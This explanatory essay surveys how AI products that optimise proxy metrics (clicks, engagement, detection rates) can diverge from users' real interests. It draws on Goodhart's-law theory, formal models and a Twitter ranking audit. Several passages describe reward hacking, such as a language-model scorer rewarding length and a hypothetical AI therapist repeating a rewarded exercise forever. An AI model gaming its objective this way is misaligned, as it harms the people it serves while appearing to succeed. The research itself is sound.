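# Cumulative harm from proxy metrics in recommender, security and diagnostic AI

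## Proxy metrics and the products that optimise them

Companies build AI products to improve something they can count. A video site counts clicks and minutes watched, the maker of a weapons scanner counts the weapons the scanner detects in tests, and the developer of a diagnostic tool counts the growths the tool finds. Each count stands in for something harder to measure, such as whether viewers are glad they watched or whether patients stay well. The count and the outcome it stands for usually improve together, but the count can also rise while the product serves its users worse.

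*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave some users very poor search results. Those users searched again and clicked on more advertisements, which looked relevant by comparison. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's executives judged long-term progress by the engine's share of all searches and by revenue per search, so a team that chose features by the closest short-term metrics, queries and revenue per user, would have kept the bug.

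The number of queries in a month equals users times visits per user times queries per visit. Poor results raise queries per visit, which should fall when people find what they need quickly. Kohavi and colleagues argued that visits per user is a better guide because satisfied people come back. Bing made it a key part of the score it uses to judge experiments.

A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that people build or tune a system to improve in place of the outcome they intend. Queries per user was a proxy metric, and the intended outcome was that people found what they were looking for. A divergence occurs when improving the proxy does not improve the intended outcome, or worsens it.

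### Three families of product

Proxy metrics can diverge from the goals they stand for in products that otherwise have little in common. Recommender systems choose what to show people next, security systems pick out people or things to stop, and diagnostic systems look for disease in images and records. Each type uses its own data and metrics. YouTube, for instance, lists click-through rate, average viewing time, likes and survey answers among the signals behind its recommendations.

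| | Recommender systems | Security systems | Diagnostic systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | A ranked list of videos, posts or goods | An alarm, a block or a risk score | A mark on an image, or a probability of disease |
| Training data | Clicks, viewing time, likes, survey answers | Past or staged cases with the label "threat" or "harmless" | Past scans and records with labels from doctors, laboratories or billing codes |
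| What the maker reports | Users, views, viewing time | Share of threats caught, attacks blocked | Share of disease caught, abnormalities found |
| What the user wants | Time well spent | Safety without needless delay | A longer or healthier life |
| Who bears an error | The viewer, and sometimes people the viewer influences | The innocent person stopped, or everyone a missed threat endangers | The patient, through a missed illness or needless treatment |

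Recommender, security and diagnostic products also differ in how soon, if at all, a company learns of its errors. When a bored viewer leaves, the loss appears in the viewing data. A commuter wrongly stopped by a security scanner did not buy it, so the ten minutes he loses may not appear in any of the maker's figures. A patient who has a harmless growth removed often never learns that it was harmless.

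### Goodhart's law

Economists encountered this problem before software engineers did. In the early 1970s, central banks in several countries tried to control inflation by targeting a measure that had moved steadily with it. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) recounts that the relationship then broke down in most cases. Charles Goodhart, an economist and longtime adviser to the Bank of England, generalised the lesson in 1975, writing that a regularity seen in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

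*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) illustrates the law with wedding rings. Ring sales predict weddings and, more loosely, births a year or so later. But if a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry without rings and have children anyway.

Most people now know the law in the wording that the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised in 1997 in *'Improving ratings'*, an article about audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is stronger than the original, since Goodhart wrote of a tendency, and a target can remain useful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) sets out conditions in which a proxy loses its correlation with the goal among the highest scorers while the goal keeps improving, a pattern it calls benign. The damaging pattern is overoptimisation,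 which means pushing a proxy past the point where further gains in it lower the intended outcome.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart affects every inexact measure. Suppose a recommender ranks videos by a score equal to each video's true worth to the viewer plus random noise. The top videos are there partly because they are good and partly because they were lucky; perhaps their first few viewers happened to be fans. If worth and noise are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, a video that scores 3 points above average is typically only 1.5 points better than average. Viewers still gain from the ranking, though less than the scores suggest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest variant to address, since a designer can use standard statistics to adjust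 extreme scores towards the average. But that depends on how the noise is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that if enormous errors are common enough, selecting harder on the proxy can do harm.

In extremal Goodhart, optimising a proxy pushes the product into conditions where the proxy no longer tracks the goal as it did before. Viewing time is informative over an ordinary evening. A YouTube employee gives the example of someone who watches 20 minutes of Wimbledon highlights and a few seconds of match analysis, and who probably preferred the highlights. The same employee admits to staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. The fourth hour of viewing is much weaker evidence of satisfaction than the first 20 minutes, so a system that maximises total hours will drift towards conditions where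 viewing time is least informative.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on a correlation without considering what causes what. Thomas and Uminsky summarise work in which Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer found that accidental injuries and colonoscopies were among the entries in medical records that best predicted a later stroke. Neither makes sense as a cause of stroke, but people who see doctors frequently collect more entries of every kind, including stroke diagnoses. The prediction may hold up if nobody acts on it, but a health service that cut colonoscopies to prevent strokes would prevent none. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example of causal Goodhart in language models. If informative answers tend to be long, a scoring model may come to reward length, and training against it then produces longer answers that are no better.

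Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with aims of its own. Sellers who know that a site ranks goods by their reviews can buy fake ones, and entire marketplaces sell them. Security products face this problem constantly because attackers study what a detector checks and change exactly that. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, model a related case in which the training data are honest but people later manipulate their details. Some standard methods then produce biased prediction rules, although a statistician who knows what manipulation costs can correct for it in advance.

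Gaming a metric can open a wide gap between reported and actual performance. Thomas and Uminsky report that in England's health service in the 2000s, official figures showed 90% of emergency patients being seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey said they had been. Faulty memory may explain some of the difference, but hospitals had also cancelled operations to free staff for the emergency room and kept patients waiting in queues of ambulances.

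### Reading a detector's numbers

An invented example illustrates most of the statistical terms used to describe security and diagnostic products. A scanner checks 10,000 people entering a stadium, of whom 10 carry a weapon. The base rate, the share of true cases among everyone checked, is therefore 0.1%. The scanner's sensitivity, the share of true cases that it flags, is 90%, so it catches 9 of the 10 weapons. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags, is 5%, so it also flags about 500 of the 9,990 harmless people.

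The guards therefore face about 509 alarms, of which 9 are right. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are true cases, is under 2%. With base rate *b*, sensitivity *s* and false positive rate *f*, the general formula is:

positive predictive value = *s* × *b* / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

Most of the alarms are false mainly because the base rate is low. If 1,000 of the 10,000 people carried weapons, two in three alarms from the same machine would be correct. In the original crowd, even perfect sensitivity would barely help, since only 10 of about 510 alarms would be correct. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.5% would help far more, raising the positive predictive value to about 15%.

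Makers often report the area under the curve (AUC) instead. This is the probability that a model scores a random true case above a random non-case, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If the stadium scanner gives only a yes or a no, and ties count as half, its AUC is about 0.93. That is a respectable score, but it would be the same whether the crowd contained 10 weapons or 1,000, because AUC doesn't depend on the base rate. A buyer who knows only the AUC can't tell how many people the guards will search per weapon found.

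The scanner may still be worth having. Five hundred one-minute bag checks take a little over eight hours of other people's time, and keeping nine weapons out of a stadium could easily justify that. The proxy becomes a problem if the maker optimises for sensitivity alone and false alarms increase until tired guards let people through unchecked.

### Divergence, inaccuracy, exploitation and false advertising

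Harm from a proxy is easy to confuse with other kinds of harm. For example, the maker of a home security program might tune it to raise the number of "threats blocked". If the program then starts counting harmless tracking files and users learn to dismiss its warnings, the harm comes from divergence, because the program does what its maker tuned it to do without making users safer. If it mistakes someone's tax return for a virus and deletes it, the fault is ordinary inaccuracy. If the maker tries to sell an upgrade by displaying frightening warnings it knows are baseless, it is deliberately exploiting its users. If the maker advertises protection against attacks that the program cannot detect, that is false advertising, whatever number the engineers were tuning.

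Inaccuracy and divergence need different remedies. Better engineering fixes inaccuracy, but it can make a divergence worse, because a more capable system will optimise the wrong metric further. In *Position*, a paper on the competing meanings of "AI alignment", Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) similarly distinguish harms caused by misdirected competence from those caused by incompetence, and treat malicious use as a separate source of harm. Outright manipulation is not rare. Thomas and Uminsky cite a survey of about 11,000 shopping websites that found "dark patterns", design tricks such as misdirection and obstruction, on 1,254 of them. Treating all of those as accidents of measurement would badly overstate the effect of proxies.

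Real cases can involve both divergence and exploitation. The bank Wells Fargo measured long-term customer relationships by the number of products it sold to each customer, and put its staff under intense pressure to raise that number. Employees opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts. The bank's choice of metric and its staff's dishonesty both contributed to the harm. A company that keeps a metric after learning that it hurts users has also moved some way from divergence towards exploitation.

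### Compared with what?

Any claim that a product does harm also needs an alternative to compare it with. A video recommender has at least three. The first is no recommender, with viewers relying on search and links from friends. The second is an older product, such as the single "Trending" page where YouTube ranked videos by popularity in 2008. By YouTube's own account, that page drew few viewers. The third is the same recommender with a different objective. YouTube made such a change in 2012, when it added viewing time to its signals because clicks had proved misleading, and views immediately fell by 20%.

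That drop is good evidence that the choice of objective changes what people watch. YouTube believed viewers were getting more value, but views would also have fallen if the recommendations had become worse, so the drop is poor evidence that viewers were better off.

Isolating the harm from a proxy metric requires changing the recommender's objective while holding the rest of the product fixed. Comparing the recommender with no product measures its overall effect, good and bad together, and a recommender can be far better than nothing but still worse than the same one with a better target. Comparing it with an older product mixes the effect of the objective with that of every other change made since.

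Researchers outside YouTube often rely on viewing histories that users donate, but Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* points out that researchers cannot use these to separate what people wanted to see from what the recommender led them to. Companies can avoid this problem by running experiments that randomly assign users to different versions of a product. Someone still has to choose what to measure, though. When Bing compared its search engine with and without a bug, the version with the bug scored higher on queries and revenue.

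## When optimising an incomplete measure leaves people worse off

Most proxy metrics leave something out. A video site can count clicks exactly and estimate satisfaction from surveys, but it has no good measure of whether its users sleep well or get along with their neighbours. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) modelled such omissions mathematically to find when optimising an incomplete measure must eventually make people worse off. That depends on how the things people value compete with each other and how far the neglected ones can fall.

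### A recommender with four attributes

The model represents the world as *L* attributes that people value, where more of each is better. A utility function *U* combines them into one score for how well off people are. A resource limit, *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, rules out unlimited amounts of everything, and each attribute *k* has a minimum *b*ₖ. The designer gives the system a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. The system then changes the world gradually, staying within the limit, until the proxy is as high as possible.

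Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue (A), quality of engagement (B), diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Utility is A + B + C + D. The sum A² + B² + C² + D² can't exceed 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard, so the designers use A + B as the proxy.

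Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the feed starts as a chronological list that generates little revenue but plenty of diversity and well-being.

| Stage | A | B | C | D | Proxy (A + B) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Peak | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Past the peak | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy helped at first. Under this limit, raising an attribute that is already high requires giving up more of the others, so at the start each point of revenue reduces diversity by only about a seventh of a point. Where utility peaks, the exchange is one for one. At (7, 7, 1, 1), diversity falls at a rate of seven points per point of revenue, and the last 1% of growth in the proxy reduces utility from 16 to 14.1.

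A company that stopped at the peak would have helped its users. But a team watching only the proxy couldn't have known where to stop, because A + B rises smoothly through 10 with no sign that utility has started to fall. If the team compared each version of the feed with the previous one, the newer version would always score higher on the proxy.

Choosing a different pair of attributes would not have helped, since maximising any two of the four ends at a utility of 14.1. A proxy with three attributes ends at about 17.3, above the start but below the peak. Whether users end up worse off also depends on the starting point. An older feed that wasted much of its users' attention might begin at (1, 1, 5, 5), with a utility of 12. Maximising A + B would take that feed to the same 14.1 and leave its users better off.

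### How bad it can get

Theorem 1 covers any continuous proxy that leaves out at least one attribute and rises with each attribute it includes. If optimisation settles at a state *s*\*, every attribute *k* that the proxy leaves out is at its floor (*s*\*ₖ = *b*ₖ). This is because, if one of those attributes were still above its floor, the system could lower it slightly, spend the freed resource on an attribute in the proxy and score higher, so optimisation would not have settled.

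Ending at the floor need not be a disaster, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that it may even be the best outcome. Their Theorem 2 identifies when the damage has no limit. It states that these two conditions are equivalent:

- For every utility level *u*, the set of states {*s* : *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u*} is compact.
- For every *u*, every such proxy and every attribute *k* it leaves out, there is a number *B* such that, if *b*ₖ < *B*, full optimisation drives utility to *u* or below.

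A set of states is compact when it includes its edges and does not extend to infinity. Here that means anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction eventually exceeds the resource limit or pushes utility below *u*. Diminishing returns usually produce this pattern, because each extra unit of revenue is worth less, or requires giving up more of everything else, than the one before.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives a case without diminishing returns. Two attributes obey *x* + *y* ≤ 5, utility is *x* + 2*y*, and the proxy is *y* alone. Moving a unit from *x* to *y* raises utility by 1, so maximising the incomplete proxy also maximises utility.

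Another of Neth's examples shows that the harm depends on how far the neglected attribute can fall. Let 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, with utility *x* + *y* and proxy *x*. If neither attribute can fall below zero, optimisation ends with *x* at about 4.25 and *y* at 0. This leaves people who began at (3, 3) worse off and people who began at (2, 2) slightly better off. If *y* can fall to −10, the system pushes it there to gain an extra 0.07 of *x*, and utility ends at about −5.7. If *y* can fall to −1,000, utility ends at about −996. Theorem 2 therefore predicts unlimited harm only where the neglected attributes can get worse without limit.

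Neth also objects that compactness excludes every utility function with a lower limit, although proxies can plainly do harm even if there is a limit to how bad life can get. Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds if some neglected attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. When it holds, full optimisation leaves people worse off than they started. In the recommender example, no state with community well-being (D) at zero has a utility above 17.3. If the proxy omits D, any feed that starts above 17.3 will therefore end lower than it began, however well the designers measure everything else.

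### Products that fit the model

Social media and video feeds fit these conditions fairly well. Attention and screen space are limited, companies can keep tuning a feed for years, and the score they use omits some of what users care about. But users can leave, which limits how bad the feed can get for any one of them and makes part of the loss show up in the company's own figures. People harmed by a feed they never use lack that protection.

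The model applies more narrowly to a weapons scanner. Lowering the scanner's alarm threshold catches more weapons but delays more innocent people, which is the kind of trade-off the model describes. However, a venue has a limited number of guards and will notice long queues, which limits how far it can lower the threshold. A better sensor can also catch more weapons without raising more false alarms. This loosens the resource limit that the model holds fixed, so the proxy and the neglected attributes can improve together.

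The fit is weakest for a diagnostic model that a company trains once and then leaves unchanged, because optimisation of its proxy stops at release. The developer may still have optimised the proxy too far before then.

### Updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose changing the proxy as conditions change. They define an attribute's sensitivity as (∂*U*/∂*s*ᵢ) / (∂*C*/∂*s*ᵢ), roughly the utility people gain per unit of resource spent on it. In the recommender example, this equals 1/(2*s*ᵢ). At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement quality but 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so A + B is the right proxy. At the peak, all four sensitivities are 0.1 and the designers should stop. If they continue past the peak, C + D becomes the right proxy.

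Theorem 3 generalises this. A proxy built from the most sensitive attributes raises true utility in some neighbourhood of the current state, provided the system does not waste resources. The designers must step in before the system leaves that neighbourhood, so the system must not change the world faster than they can react.

Freezing the neglected attributes is safe but can be useless. In the example, holding both diversity and well-being at 7 uses 98 of the 100 units, which leaves revenue and engagement at 1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get a better result with a system that, at each step, trades the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive one and holds the rest still. Under standard assumptions about diminishing returns, this reaches the best feasible state.

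Neth objects that a company able to measure every attribute and its sensitivity would have little need for a proxy. A less demanding approach requires only that someone can tell when things are getting worse and stop the optimisation. Even that is difficult when harm takes years to appear or has several possible causes. YouTube faced the same difficulty when it added viewing time to its proxy in 2012.

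### Small errors with large effects

A proxy can also fail by rewarding a step towards a goal as if it were the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. Common methods of learning from people's choices do not distinguish between these reasons, so they can score a useful step as valuable in itself.

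Their model has three states: a common state with a reward of 0, a stepping stone with a reward of −1 and a goal with a large reward, say 100. After reaching the goal, the system returns to the common state and waits there for about 100 steps on average before it can move on. The best policy keeps cycling through the three states, which gives a total reward of 99 every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step.

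Now suppose the proxy wrongly gives the stepping stone a reward of 5. On the proxy, going round earns about 1.03 per step, but staying there earns 5. A system that maximises the proxy will stay on the stepping stone forever, at a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result in this model. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion between means and ends has this effect once the goal is valuable enough and the wait long enough.

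The theorem covers only this three-state world, but Marklund and colleagues identify two features that could make other settings vulnerable. People can rarely reach the goal, and the system can repeat at will a step that is promising but unrewarding in itself. They describe a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder, whose patients practise resisting a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. Since a cured patient leaves, a therapist rewarded for each successful exercise does best by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely. As they say, a well-meaning company would notice and fix this, but the therapist might then repeat a different intermediate step instead. Bing's queries-per-user metric had a similar flaw.

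*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, August 2026) proves an even more general result. It assumes developers can guarantee that a system's values are within a small tolerance α of people's values in all but a small share β of sampled states. However small α and β are, some proxy passes this test and is still catastrophic, meaning that unlimited optimisation drives expected true value to its minimum.

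The construction copies the true values almost everywhere but adds a very narrow spike that gives the worst state the top score. For example, suppose a railway controller has four ways to set two switches. People value them at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. The controller's measure gives the first three the same scores but gives the crash a 1. Any system that searches all four settings for the highest score will choose the crash.

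Cross and colleagues acknowledge that their spiked proxy is "not particularly natural". They prove that catastrophic proxies exist but don't estimate how often training produces them, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. They also show that a proxy can include every attribute and still be unsafe, because it may weigh them wrongly. The loss of utility depends on how wrong the weights are. In the recommender example, a proxy that includes all four attributes but counts revenue double ends with a utility of about 18.9 out of 20. Utility falls towards 10 only when the weight on revenue is extreme.

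### When imperfect proxies are harmless

Whether a real system would find a narrow spike depends on how it searches. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied policy gradient, a standard method of training language models by making high-scoring outputs more likely. They prove that if a proxy is wrong only about outputs that the model almost never produces at first, training on the proxy gives nearly the same result as training on the true reward. The longer the training, the rarer those outputs must be at the start for this to hold. The result still covers many errors that would be disastrous under unlimited optimisation.

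Some errors in a proxy can help training. A model that often gives a mediocre answer and rarely an excellent one can stall at the mediocre answer when the scores are perfectly accurate. If the proxy scores the mediocre answer too low, training can reach the excellent one sooner. Shang and colleagues prove these results for a simplified kind of model. In their experiments with full language models, measures of proxy quality based on the theory usually predicted performance after training better than plain accuracy did, though sometimes still weakly.

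A different approach ignores the search process and asks what the highest-scoring items are like. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which pushing the metric too far is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi extend this to four outcomes:

| Outcome | What happens as selection on the proxy becomes stricter |
|---|---|
| None | The proxy stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum |
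| Benign | The proxy becomes uninformative among top scorers, but the goal still reaches its maximum |
| Weak | The goal stays below its maximum |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum |

Majka and El-Mhamdi model the proxy as the goal plus an error. If both follow bell curves, with variances *a* and *b* and covariance *c*, then raising the selection threshold by one point raises the average goal by about (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*) points. For example, if the goal is benefit to people, with a variance of 4, and the error is uncorrelated with it and has a variance of 1, each one-point rise in the threshold adds about 0.8 points of benefit. As long as the goal varies more than the error, stricter selection keeps raising the average goal.

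The formula can give a negative value if the error varies more than true worth and is largest for the worst items. With *a* = 1, *b* = 9 and *c* = −2, each extra point on the proxy lowers the goal by a sixth of a point. Clickbait would behave this way if the emptiest articles had the most misleading headlines.

Errors that are occasionally enormous are more dangerous. If they are unrelated to true worth, and true worth has no such extremes, the result is the weak law. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a strong case in which the least worthy items have the largest errors. In one version, doubling the threshold cuts the average worth of the selected items to about a quarter.

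Optimising a proxy too hard can also backfire when its errors are never extreme. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that such errors can't cause overoptimisation if they are independent of true worth. Yet the scoring models examined in the paper had no extreme errors, and earlier experiments had found that optimising such models too hard lowers quality. The paper suggests that the errors may have depended on true worth. Suppose a proxy scores very good and very bad items exactly but makes random errors about middling ones. Its errors average out to zero, but nearly all the highest scores will belong to middling items overrated by chance, so selecting only the top scorers gives results no better than average.

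Optimisation therefore need not produce the rise and fall seen in the recommender example. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) also lists steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. A proxy that overrates every option by the same amount is inaccurate but harmless, because it still ranks them correctly. Some language models generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. For these, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies when overoptimisation must reduce quality and offers a method for choosing how strongly to favour high scores. In its experiments, this more cautious selection clearly outperformed always keeping the top scorer.

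*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a result called Goldilocks' Law: however little information designers can supply about what people want, some proxy built from it improves on the starting point if the system optimises it gently enough, for instance by stopping early. The paper also gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed proxy leads to catastrophe. Marklund et al. judge, however, that most documented cases of systems exploiting flawed objectives have been benign, and that designers can typically fix the objective once they see the problem.

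### What the models leave unmeasured

None of these results shows how large the divergence is in any deployed product. The fall from 16 to 14.1 in the recommender example has no unit, and a different resource limit would change its size. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems describe where optimisation ends but not how long it takes, so users' welfare might keep rising for as long as a feed is in use. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical work on how often real metrics have the harmful extreme errors described in their theory.

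Neth defines two losses that one could try to measure. Actual proxy loss is how much worse off people are than before the optimisation, which is about 1.9 in the recommender example. Ideal proxy loss is how much worse off they are than they could have been, which is about 5.9. A product can have a negative actual loss and a large ideal loss, meaning its users are better off than before but less so than they could have been. A company would need to know how well off its users are to calculate either loss for a real feed, and it adopted a proxy because that was hard to measure.

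## Engagement as a measure of what users want

Social media companies rank posts mainly by engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, replies, shares and viewing time. They treat it as a guide to revealed preference, which is what people's behaviour suggests they want. Stated preference is what people say they want. Behaviour is easier to collect than survey answers. Holding people's attention also makes money, since advertising brings in the vast majority of platforms' revenue (ProMarket, *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media*, 2025). Engagement fails as a proxy for what users want when they keep clicking on things they would rather not see.

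### How a feed ranks posts

X (formerly Twitter) published the working weights of its "For You" feed on 13 August 2026, as Antipov (2026) reported in the Russian news article *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post about the code, explains how the feed uses these weights.

When someone opens the feed, X's software gathers a few thousand candidate posts, some from accounts the person follows and some from strangers. A model called Phoenix then makes about sixty predictions for each post, such as the probability that this person will like it, reply to it, copy its link or report it. The software multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

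score = *w*₁ × *p*₁ + *w*₂ × *p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ × *p*ₙ

Here *p*₁ is the predicted probability of the first action and *w*₁ is its weight. In August 2026 a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and a report −234. The software sorts the posts by score, keeps 50 and shows 35.

Suppose three posts compete for the top of one person's feed, with these invented predictions:

| Post | Like | Reply | Copy link | Score | Score if a reply had a weight of 1 |
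|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 30% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| A political insult | 6% | 6% | 0.1% | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| A guide to bicycle repair | 10% | 1% | 1% | 0.30 | 0.26 |

With X's weights, the insult ranks first because this person is fairly likely to reply and argue with it. If X cut the weight on replies from 5 to 1, the repair guide would rank first and the insult last. The only change would be in the company's view of how much a reply matters, since the person's tastes and the model's predictions would stay the same.

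The weights apply to predictions about one viewer, not to counts of what other people have done. Some readers of the code divided the report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes. Reports are so rare that they need a large weight to have any effect. If Phoenix predicted a one-in-a-thousand chance that this viewer would report the insult, the insult's score would fall by 0.234, enough to put it last.

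X also adjusts the scores afterwards. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75%, and a further step spreads out similar posts. The final order therefore depends mostly, but not entirely, on predicted engagement.

### A user with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host. When a guest absent-mindedly finishes a bowl of potato chips, the host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl. The guest may have wanted the host to take it away, though a refill would have been fine if the bowl had held salad.

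In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The impulsive self responds only to the item on the screen. With probability *p* the item appeals to it, and the user moves on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. Each item is worth *v* on average to the reflective self until it has had enough, after which further items are worth nothing to it. After each item, it still wants more with probability *q*. For every item, the user also gives up *W*, the value of whatever else they could be doing.

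On average, the user sees 1/(1 − *q*) items that the reflective self wants, followed by *p*/(1 − *p*) more before the impulsive self lets go. This gives:

average session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

average net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *W* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

Raising either *p* or *q* lengthens the session. But if *v* is greater than *W*, raising *q* makes the user better off and raising *p* alone makes the user worse off. The table shows this for *v* = 1.5 and *W* = 1.

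| Version of the feed | *p* | *q* | Items per session | Items wanted | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 10 | 4 |
| More satisfying | 0.5 | 0.923 | 14 | 13 | 5.5 |
| More compulsive | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 10 | 1 |

A company that records only session length would see the same improvement in both new versions. If it kept making the feed more compulsive, sessions would grow to 15 items as the net value fell to zero. Past that point the reflective self, which decides whether to open the app, would decide against it. Kleinberg and colleagues use this effect to explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

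Appealing to impulse is not always harmful. If the compulsive version also raised the average value of an item from 1.5 to 1.9, the net value would be 5, higher than in the original. The effect depends on what content is available and which kinds the platform shifts towards. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that the platform cares only about its users' welfare, so the harm in their model comes from misreading behaviour.

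Several kinds of evidence could help a platform tell the two versions apart. For example, the app could stop after every item and ask whether the user wants to continue. The impulsive self would no longer be in control, and sessions would fall from 14 items to 13 in the satisfying version but to 10 in the compulsive one. In practice, the results would be less clear because pauses also annoy people who are enjoying themselves.

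Return visits are also evidence of what users want, and Bing relied on them for a similar reason. But in the model, a user keeps visiting until the net value reaches zero, so one person's visits don't show that the value is falling until they stop. Across millions of people with different limits, the number who leave would rise more gradually. Visits are also less informative if people open an app out of habit, which the model assumes they don't.

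The platform could also ask people what they want. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that even a small amount of such data can help a company interpret behaviour. However, their model treats the reflective self's judgement as correct, which is open to dispute. Someone who enjoys an hour of silly videos and feels guilty afterwards may still have gained something from it.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

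*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) compared Twitter's engagement ranking with users' stated preferences. Between 11 and 27 February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States, who installed a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for them and hid those posts from view. The researchers also collected the ten latest posts from accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all of these posts in random order. Some took part more than once, so the study collected 1,730 completed surveys.

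The researchers had registered their hypotheses and methods in advance. The table gives the main differences, measured in standard deviations (SD). The SD here is based on how much participants' average ratings varied in the chronological timeline.

| Outcome | Engagement timeline compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 SD |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 SD |
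| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 SD |
| Partisanship of posts | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility towards the reader's or author's political opponents | +0.24 SD |
| Readers' feelings towards their own side | +0.08 SD |
| Readers' feelings towards the other side | −0.17 SD |
| Wanting to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 SD |
| Wanting to see such posts, political posts only | −0.18 SD |

Participants saw at least slight anger in 62% of the political posts that the algorithm chose, against 52% of those in the chronological timeline. They saw hostility towards political opponents in 44%, against 37%. The algorithm's political posts made them feel worse about the other side 38% of the time, against 34% for the chronological ones.

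Readers reported feeling happier with the engagement timeline, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious, with anger rising the most. Milli and colleagues had expected happiness to rise and the other three emotions to fall. The algorithm seems to have selected for strong reactions in general.

However, participants said they wanted to see posts like 64.8% of those in the engagement timeline, compared with 62.6% in the chronological one. They rejected about 13% in each. The engagement timeline did slightly better, but it should have done worse if the algorithm had mainly exploited moments of weakness. Twitter had similarly written in an article for TensorFlow (2019) that both its metrics and its user surveys showed more satisfaction with a ranked timeline.

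For political posts, the result reversed. Participants wanted 55.7% of the political posts the algorithm chose, compared with 59.8% of those in the chronological timeline, and rejected 22% compared with 16%. The two timelines contained similar numbers of political posts, so the algorithm must have done better than the chronological timeline on other subjects. Engagement therefore diverged from stated preference only on politics, and about 30% of participants' timelines contained no political posts.

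Anger may explain only part of the drop. The algorithm doubled the share of right-leaning posts among the political posts that left-leaning participants saw, from 8% to 16%. For right-leaning participants, the share of left-leaning posts stayed at 21%. Some participants may have rejected posts because the posts were hostile, and others because they disagreed with them.

The audit compared two whole feeds rather than two objectives for a single ranker, so engagement ranking may not explain every difference between the timelines. Elon Musk, who owned Twitter, filled 1,387 of roughly 17,300 places in the engagement timelines, compared with 151 in the chronological ones. During the study, the news site Platformer reported that Twitter had added code to boost his posts, which Musk denied. The chronological timeline has its own bias towards accounts that post constantly. The news agency Reuters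 appeared there 532 times, but only 14 times in the engagement timeline.

The participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey, and 77% leaned left. They also gave their ratings immediately after reading each post. Testing whether such reactions last would require experiments that change people's feeds over weeks or months.

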